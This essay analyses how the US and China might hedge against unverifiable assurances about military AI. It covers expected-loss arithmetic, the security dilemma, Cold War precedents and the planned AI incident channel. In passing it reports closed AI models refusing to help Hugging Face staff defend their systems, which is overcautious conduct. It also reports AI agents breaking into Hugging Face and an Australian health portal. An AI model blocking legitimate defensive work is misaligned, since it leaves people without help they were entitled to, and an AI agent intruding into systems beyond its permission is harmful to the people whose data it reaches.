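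The war with Iran has raised the same question on a much larger scale. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and choose targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many officers were presumably working at once and some targets may have been on lists for years. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

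If the Pentagon publishes records of its AI-assisted strikes, a Chinese analyst will learn most from how long each officer had to look at a target, what information was on the screen and how often officers rejected the machine's suggestions. If they rejected one suggestion in ten, they were probably exercising some judgment. If they approved every suggestion within seconds, the United States could truthfully tell Beijing that a human had been involved in every strike, even though the officers had probably exercised little judgment.

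## How should a government act on an assurance it cannot check?

Inspectors will not be able to check most promises about military AI for years, if ever, but the United States and China have to decide now how far to rely on each other's word. A government in that position can hedge by taking a precaution that would limit the damage if an assurance turned out to be false. Whether a hedge is worth having depends on how likely the rival is to break its promise, how much harm a breach would do, and how much the government would waste on the hedge if the rival kept its promise.

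### What a hedge is worth

In an invented example, a government loses 200 units from a breach if it has no hedge and 50 if it has one. The hedge costs 10 whether or not a breach occurs. If the chance of a breach is 10%, the government expects to lose 20 without the hedge (10% of 200) and 15 with it (10 for the hedge plus 10% of 50). It should therefore buy the hedge even though the assurance is 90% reliable.

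The hedge is worth keeping if the chance that the promise fails is greater than the hedge's cost divided by the damage it prevents, here 10/150, or about 6.7%. A government should therefore drop this hedge only if it is more than 93% sure that the promise will hold. American forecasts that a country would not seek the bomb were right about 85% of the time, which is below that threshold.

Officials can disagree about how likely a rival is to break its word and still agree on what to do. If one official sees a 10% chance that China will break the Shenzhen understanding and another sees a 60% chance, both should buy this hedge. If a breach would do only 80 units of damage without the hedge, the hedge would prevent 30 of those units, the break-even probability would rise to 33%, and the two officials would disagree about buying it.

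### When a hedge provokes the rival

The example so far assumes that the hedge has no effect on the rival. If the chance of a breach is 20% without the hedge, the government expects to lose 40. A hedge that leaves that chance unchanged cuts the expected loss to 20. But the rival may take the hedge for preparation to attack, and become more likely to break its word. If the chance of a breach rises to 40%, the government expects to lose 30, which is still less than 40. At 60% it expects to lose 40, the same as without the hedge, and above 60% the hedge leaves it worse off.

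| Chance of a breach without the hedge | Expected loss without the hedge | The hedge pays if the chance of a breach with it stays below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0% (so it never pays) |
| 10% | 20 | 20% |
| 20% | 40 | 60% |
| 30% | 60 | 100% |

A government that thinks its rival is probably sincere has the most to fear from provoking it. If the government puts the chance of a breach at 10% without a hedge, hedging stops being worthwhile once it doubles that chance. At 30%, the government would be as well off hedging as not, even if hedging made a breach certain.

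The example leaves out the cost of a race. If the rival buys weapons in response and the government spends another 25 to keep up, the expected loss with the hedge rises to 45 (10 + 25 + 20% of 50), more than the 40 expected without it, even though the rival is no more likely to break its promise. The example also leaves out deterrence, since a rival that would gain less from a breach may be less tempted to commit one. If the hedge lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to 10%, the expected loss falls to 15 (10 + 10% of 50).

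The risk of provoking a rival by taking precautions is part of what political scientists call the security dilemma. Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states respond, and everyone may end up in more danger even if nobody wanted a conflict. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defending is easier and other states can tell that a government's weapons are defensive, it can protect itself without alarming them.

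It is often hard to tell defensive uses of AI from offensive ones. The same targeting software could help an army hold a border or cross one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that they used an open Chinese model instead. It is less clear that AI favours the attacker, since cheap drones have made it very hard for either army in Ukraine to advance.

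### Broken promises and self-made races

Jervis had already described two camps in an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Deterrence theorists fear that a rival will exploit trust, while spiral theorists fear that a government which assumes the worst will create the race it predicts.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is a good historical case for the deterrence theorists. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, with no treaty or inspectors in place. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It must have been preparing them for months. The United States, which was not ready, resumed underground testing within about two weeks but did not begin its own atmospheric tests until April 1962. President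 John F. Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The Soviet Union had some excuse, because the United States had announced at the end of 1959 that it no longer felt bound, and France, an American ally, had begun testing in 1960.

Deterrence theorists' argument about timing is even stronger today. China could switch off human approval on its drones in minutes, but a government that has neglected its drone defences may need years to build them. Some people who want AI companies to slow down share the worry. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk" (quoted in ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

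Spiral theorists can point to the multiple warheads that the United States put on its missiles to get past a large Soviet missile defence that Moscow never built. The United States began deploying them in 1970, and its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union did not limit them. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was fitting multiple warheads to its own missiles, which were bigger and could carry more. American officials then worried for years that those warheads could destroy American missile silos in a surprise attack. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. But the Soviet Union might have built such missiles anyway, and the American warheads may have persuaded it to give up on a large defence, as Paul Nitze suggested.

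Computer chips are the present-day example. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and the same week China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". Trump acknowledged part of the problem, telling reporters that if the United States would not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves", KJZZ reported. But a trade reprisal is much less serious than a broken promise about weapons, and nobody has shown that chip controls make Chinese commanders more likely to let drones attack on their own.

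Jervis thought that spiral theorists and deterrence theorists disagreed less about theory than about what the rival was like. Hardly any spiral theorist would have advised trusting Hitler, and deterrence theorists can accept that two frightened governments may start a war that neither intended. But a government usually has to choose a policy before it knows which kind of rival it faces.

### Which hedges alarm a rival least?

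A government can start with precautions that limit the damage if the rival breaks its assurance. Hospitals and power companies can fix flaws in their software, and armies can practise fighting with their networks down and protect parked aircraft from drones. These measures are hard to mistake for preparations to attack because they would not help anyone invade China.

Even so, defence can frighten a rival. During the Cold War both superpowers worried that a country with good missile defences might strike first and rely on them to stop the other's weakened retaliation, and in 1972 they agreed to limit such defences. The United States continued defensive research on germs after it gave up germ weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet germ programme who later defected, wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a weapons programme until he toured their old facilities in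 December 1991.

Gathering intelligence is usually inexpensive and unprovocative because every government expects it. It is most useful when analysts have little confidence in their estimate. Suppose the 10% chance of a breach in the first example is an average, and the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. Without more information, the government should hedge, with an expected loss of 15. If spies could find out which figure was right, the government would skip the hedge at 2%, with an expected loss of 4, and buy it at 18%, with an expected loss of 19. The average would be 11.5, so the intelligence is worth up to 3.5 units, about a third of the price of the hedge.

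But some spying looks like preparation for war. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state may break into a rival's networks only to watch for threats, but a rival that discovers the intrusion has to assume it might be preparation for sabotage. Such an intrusion would be especially dangerous in a network that carries launch orders.

Talking to the rival is a gentler way to collect information. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue was how the United States could "get visibility into where China is going" with AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that Americans who shut themselves out would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Her remarks gave Chinese officials who read them a good reason to disclose less in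 such talks.

Scott Bessent's preferred hedge is a technical lead. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, he also said American laboratories had to stay ahead because a lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. A lead gives a government time to react. In September, Trump put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News. If he was right, and American agencies needed three months to notice that China was racing to build superhuman AI, the United States would have about nine months left. A lead in the most advanced models would help much less against autonomous drones, which run on small models.

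China cannot easily tell whether the United States wants a lead for safety or for dominance. It would probably find faster American research less threatening than American efforts to hold it back, such as the chip controls.

The most alarming hedge is to deploy the same weapon the rival has promised not to use. If the United States let its own drones attack without approval in case China did, it would abandon the restraint it was asking for. A government can instead keep the ability to deploy the weapon without doing so. After the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, American military leaders insisted on safeguards that included better monitoring and staying ready to resume such tests quickly. The United States stayed ready for years but never resumed them. But the safeguards also included a vigorous programme of underground tests, so the treaty did little to slow the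 development of new weapons.

An equivalent for AI would be to develop autonomous software but keep human approval switched on. That would allow a faster response to a breach, but a foreign observer could not see whether approval was on, so China might find this barely more reassuring than full deployment.

### Making an assurance more useful

Governments can also reduce the risk by improving the assurance itself, most simply by agreeing what its words mean. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they wanted "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations compared their accounts, concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Vague words can help two leaders end a summit on good terms, but they are little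 use to an officer who has to decide whether a drone may fire. For Shenzhen, the governments could define human involvement as a named officer seeing the evidence for each target and having enough time to reject it. Precise wording creates loopholes too, as Pakistan showed by stopping just short of "possessing" a bomb, so negotiators would need to choose the act they care about most.

Writing the promise down would help even before anyone published it, because negotiators often don't discover that they disagree until they have to settle on a sentence in two languages. The 2015 hacking promise was in writing, which gave American officials specific text to cite when they later accused China of breaking it.

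Assurances should also have a date on which the official must renew or withdraw them. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has only about two years left in office. The official's statement can expire without releasing the rival from its promise. The yearly certifications on Pakistan worked this way and went on for too long, but in 1990 the need to sign again forced President George H. W. Bush to stop vouching for Pakistan. An open-ended statement would have let him say nothing.

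An official can say in advance what evidence would change his mind. On 4 September 1962 Kennedy told the public that there was no evidence of offensive Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that "the gravest issues would arise" if that changed. His assurance was soon out of date. But because he had already said that such missiles would be serious, few people could argue in October about whether they mattered. His statement also limited his freedom of action, since he could hardly have ignored the missiles after making it. Someone vouching for China's restraint today might name an exercise in which drones kept hitting moving targets with their radio links down. The rival may hide whatever the official names, so agencies should keep some of the signs they watch for secret.

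Publishing disagreements among the agencies would show readers how solid an assurance is. The secret American estimate on Iraq in October 2002 recorded the Department of Energy's doubts about the aluminium tubes. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own enrichment experts. Naming the department would have told them this without revealing anything about American spies. However, analysts may soften a dissent if they expect politicians to use it against their agency.

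#### Small steps that each side can afford to lose

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed in 1962 that rivals could build trust through a series of small concessions. One side would announce a step, carry it out and invite the other to answer with its own. Each step had to be small enough that the side taking it would still be safe if the other did nothing. In the loss example, that means starting with promises whose breach would do little harm even without a hedge.

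Kennedy did something similar in a June 1963 speech. Despite what he had said about uninspected moratoriums, he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He risked little, because the Soviet Union could not have tested there in secret for long. The test ban treaty followed in August, but the speech deserves only part of the credit, since negotiators had been working on a ban for years and the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments.

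Roytburg reports that at the Security Council in September 2026, Amodei also suggested that governments start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. A government planning to cheat on harder agreements will sign the easy ones too, so these agreements prove little about a signatory's intentions. They would still give officials practice in settling definitions and handling complaints.

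### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China have begun with talks and a proposed warning system. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety, and Bessent and He Lifeng, China's vice premier, led the first round in New York in September. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

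Later that week the White House announced a standing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both, so they are better supported than the Shenzhen understanding, for which there is only Bessent's account. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November.

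Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Compliance would be easier to check than a promise about what happens in command posts, because companies eventually put many of their models on sale.

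Much about the channel is still unclear. Three days before Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry placed the first dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trade officials may be well placed to discuss commercial models, but they have no command over military drones. The two governments separately agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but they have not explained which line an officer should use if a military AI system goes wrong.

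In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo said one likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks and said news of any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

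Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident that an American company has not reported. Getting companies to report may be the hardest part. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

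A line also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thought that an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

Most of the analysts have modest hopes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was for each side to explain which risks worried it and what it could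 do about them at home.

The channel could still help a government judge an assurance. If a fault caused a Chinese drone to fire on an American ship, a prompt warning with technical details might persuade Washington that Beijing had not broken its word. Beijing could also call a deliberate attack an accident, so the details would matter more than the speed of the warning. A year without alerts would prove very little, because Beijing might have had no incidents or might not have reported them. American agencies could learn more by taking incidents they had already discovered themselves, such as a Chinese agent's break-in to an American network, and counting how many Beijing reported.
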